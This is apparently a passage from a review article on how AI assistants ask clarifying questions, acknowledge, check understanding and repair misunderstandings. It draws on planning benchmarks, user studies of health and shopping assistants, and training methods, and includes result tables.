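$$\Delta = \min_x \max\big\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_1)\big\}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the planning problem without the fact, $\theta_1$ is the same problem with it, and $x$ is a plan. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a plan that can't be carried out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The formula selects the plan whose larger loss across the two problems is smallest. If one plan is best for both problems, $\Delta$ is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking.

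In one task, the agent plans a sweet factory's blend of ingredients using records that contain out-of-date prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the day's best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret for that price is zero. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret is 0.093.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the decisive facts with twins, each a similar fact about another object but with zero regret. An agent that understands its own plan should find more decisive facts than twins. The researchers tested four models with a second simulator, CalOp, which they had adjusted to answer more like the 19 people. The table shows what each model had found out before its first plan.

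| Model | Decisive facts found (%) | Twins found (%) | First plan impossible to carry out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 41 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 38 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 | 32 | 79 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3 | 0 | 98 |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so missing information caused most of the failures. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but found only 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

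Even a perfect questioner would find some twins, because regret depends on what the fact turns out to be. In another task, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00, which changes the plan, and another by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent can't tell before asking that the second deadline is harmless. Tang and colleagues don't report how well a skilled human planner would do in the agent's place. The benchmark's operator also reveals nothing when the agent asks whether there are any other constraints, which is one of the most natural questions. A real dispatcher would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early.

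CalOp may also make the models look worse than they would with people. It withheld the correcting fact about as often as people did (48%) and led to similar final plans, but the validation didn't cover first plans. With CalOp, DeepSeek's first plan failed on 16 of the 24 smaller tasks. People had played 22 of these, so its first plan failed on at least 14 of the 22 (64%), about twice the rate with people. CalOp may not be the cause, because the optimisation software and the rules for replies also changed between the two experiments. Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as ongoing work.

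### How people react to being asked

People seem to like good questions, at least when the subject is important to them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies at Google in which 163 people discussed their own health questions with an assistant. In the first, ten people compared an assistant that answered immediately with one instructed to ask four to ten questions first. Interviewed participants valued being asked questions even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Someone with a rash or daily headaches often doesn't know which details help to explain the problem, and clinicians train to draw them out.

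The team then used prompts and reinforcement learning to develop an assistant that asks for context. In the last study, 130 people used both this assistant and the unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the new assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers, and its efficiency. This study comes closest to testing a trained remedy on people with their own real questions. But the new assistant also had a different layout, with questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a side column. Users could therefore see an answer while being asked questions, which may partly explain their preference. The ratings also don't measure whether the health information was correct.

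In Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026), people could be satisfied and still miss mistakes. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant's help. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before each response, and the other half got the response straight away. Every participant received one response that met all the requirements in the written brief and two that each broke one.

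| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Answering questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty responses. The gap in acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions didn't make people worse at telling the two apart overall.

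People were more likely to accept a response containing a mistake if the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted these responses 60% of the time, compared with 43% when the assistant hadn't raised the topic, which was close to the 39% among people who got no questions. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited the answer but took two weeks to arrive, although the brief allowed one week and the assistant hadn't asked about delivery.

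Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra acceptance. The exchange may have made people feel that the topic was settled, or they may have liked a response that matched their choice. The experiment can't separate these, because the assistant guessed at random when it hadn't asked. Adding a third group, whose preferences the assistant knew without asking, would help separate them. Some of the extra acceptance was certainly reasonable, since the responses fitted the people who were asked better, and they requested changes based on personal preference less often (for 11% of responses, against 19% among people who weren't asked).

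If the first explanation is right, questions can give users a false sense of being understood, as Shaikh and colleagues suspected acknowledgments can. For example, once the user and the assistant have established who will install the lock, the user assumes they have also settled the delivery date.

Neither study shows how many people would give up when an assistant asks too much. In the large study, Sayres and colleagues required participants to spend at least three minutes with each assistant. Zheng and colleagues paid participants to finish and asked exactly two questions per decision, which the researchers had selected for quality. Only 17% of those who got the questions found them an effort. Repetition probably irritates people, as one complaint in the CollabLLM user study suggests, but neither study tested this.

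They also can't show whether questions put people off because of privacy concerns. The Google team gave participants in the large study anonymous accounts, let them keep their conversations private, and excluded questions about mental health. People might be more guarded with an assistant that knows their name and remembers what they say.

### Using the reply

A clarifying question is useful only if the model can use the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* measures asking questions and using the answers separately on PACIFIC, the set of conversations about financial tables. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on human conversations and had GPT-4o play the user.

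| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous questions, before training | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Asked about ambiguous questions, after training | 68% | 71% |
| Final answer correct when it had asked | 28% | 18% |
| Final answer correct on all ambiguous questions | 19% | 13% |
| Answer correct when it answered a clear question directly | 38% | 36% |

Training taught the models when to ask, but most of their answers after asking were still wrong. We estimate that 28% of Llama's answers would have been correct if it had asked about every ambiguous question and succeeded equally often afterwards. If it had asked no more often than it did, but answered as well afterwards as it did on clear questions, 26% would have been correct. The same changes would have raised Qwen from 13% to 18% and 25%, respectively. So Qwen would have gained more from answering better after asking than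 from asking more often, while Llama would have gained about equally from either.

"Post-clarification answering" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because a model that asks the wrong question gets no help from this simulated user, and the wrong answer that follows counts as a failure to use the reply. The models also got most clear questions wrong, which suggests that they were weak at reading financial tables. Still, deciding when to ask was a separate skill from answering correctly. A version of Llama that received GPT-4o's one-sentence explanations of whether to ask or answer made the right choice on 96% of ambiguous questions, but only 13% of its answers after the right choice were correct. Adding nine synthetic turns to each training dialogue raised Llama's accuracy on all ambiguous questions from 19% to 27%.

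Ask2Decide shows nearly the opposite weakness in stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was only 0.03 when it had every fact from the start, but 0.60 when it had to ask. It could use the information but didn't obtain enough of it. The comparison isn't exact, because facts that arrive one at a time are harder to use. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which models did worse when the same information came over several turns.

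### Acknowledging, checking and repairing

Most of the remedies address only one or two grounding acts. Double-turn preferences, ACT, DialogGRPO and CIGAsk all train models to ask clarification questions, and CollabLLM's interactivity score may also encourage follow-up questions. None of these methods directly rewards acknowledgments, probably because an acknowledgment doesn't change the final answer and a simulated user will continue the conversation without one.

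Understanding checks score badly for a related reason. Suppose an assistant says, "So you'll install the lock yourself, and it has to be working within a week." If it has understood correctly, the user just says yes, which earns almost nothing under a reward for new information. But the check might have prevented the mistake in the smart lock task, because it states the deadline for both the user and the model. Zheng and colleagues suggest something similar, a question after the answer that asks users to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements, but they haven't tested it.

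A model gets little practice at repair when the simulated user supplies the correction. In Ask2Decide, people often left the agent to work out what was wrong, which is when an assistant needs to ask. Agents can also recover by trial and error. GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 over the revisions. Tang and colleagues therefore base their main score on the first plan. For the same reason, a reward based on the final plan would give a model little reason to ask.

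Tutoring models are a partial exception, because a tutor has to find out what the student has grasped. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), the tutor's reward is the student's normalised learning gain, the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieves. A student who goes from 40% to 70% scores 0.5. A judge also checks that everything the tutor said was correct, and the tutor fails if it confirms a student's mistake. Ordinary assistant training rarely penalises such misplaced acknowledgments.

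*PEARL* (2026) scores the tutor's behaviour more directly. A judge reads the whole lesson, along with a record of how the student's understanding develops, and decides whether the tutor's guidance was suitable. The scoring also penalises long lessons.

Both rewards give a tutor reason to check, but under the first, a tutor that correctly guesses the student's level gets as much reward as one that asks. The tutor checks whether the student understood, while the remedies for assistants train the model only to find out what the user meant. An assistant that explains a contract or a diagnosis could also check whether the user understood.

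Another approach trains the model to keep track of what the speakers have agreed. Jokinen and Traum describe work by Biswesh Mohapatra in which a model writes out this common ground and is trained with reinforcement learning to make the record useful. A judge measures usefulness by comparing the resulting reply with the correct one. This might help models that ask good questions but misuse the answers, though a better record wouldn't by itself make a model check that the record is right.

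### Is human conversation the right standard?

Shaikh and colleagues judged models by how closely their use of grounding acts matched people's, and some of the remedies, such as ACT, also use people's behavior to decide when a model should ask. With this standard, nobody has to decide how much the user's time is worth, because people have already weighed the trouble of asking against the risk of a misunderstanding.

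However, people don't always ask when they should. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* compares people and language models in a game in which one player tells another how to build structures from blocks. The human builders rarely asked about ambiguous references, such as "the previous one", and usually carried on building. A language model sometimes asked at once which of two things the speaker meant. Some ambiguities people let pass caused confusion later. A test that treats human timing as correct would count the model's early question as a mistake, although it might have saved trouble. Jokinen and Traum recommend correcting mistakes as early as possible, because this takes less time than correcting them later.

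The builders had a good reason to carry on, since the other player could see a misplaced block. Clark and Brennan's account predicts that such differences in the situation will change how people ground, and an assistant's situation differs from a person's. An assistant can write a draft in seconds, so a wrong guess wastes little of its effort, while a colleague with an afternoon's work ahead has more reason to ask first. This favours the assistant asking fewer questions than a person would. But a colleague usually knows the project and its history, while a new user's assistant has only what is on the screen, which favours asking more. Reading a wrong draft takes the user the same effort whoever wrote it.

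The result also depends on which people the AI assistants are compared with. The crowd workers who played booking assistants asked for clarification as rarely as the AI assistants did. Doctors taking a patient's history ask far more, and they are the better comparison for Google's assistant, which people consulted about their symptoms.

Ask2Decide instead calculates what each question is worth. This avoids copying human habits, but it needs a complete list of the hidden facts and a program that can find the best plan, and few requests come with either. User ratings are easier to collect, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ratings rose along with the number of faulty responses people accepted.

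Clark and Schaefer's criterion, understanding that is sufficient for current purposes, doesn't require an assistant to sound like a person. A test based on it would measure what the user and the assistant had established before the assistant acted. Jokinen and Traum teach a scale that could help, which runs from information nobody has mentioned, through information one speaker has offered, to information the other has repeated back. In the smart lock task, the user's choice to install the lock themselves would score high because the assistant asked about it and used the answer. The one-week deadline would score low because it was in the request but the assistant never repeated it. An assistant that could track these scores could use them to identify the deadline as the thing to check.
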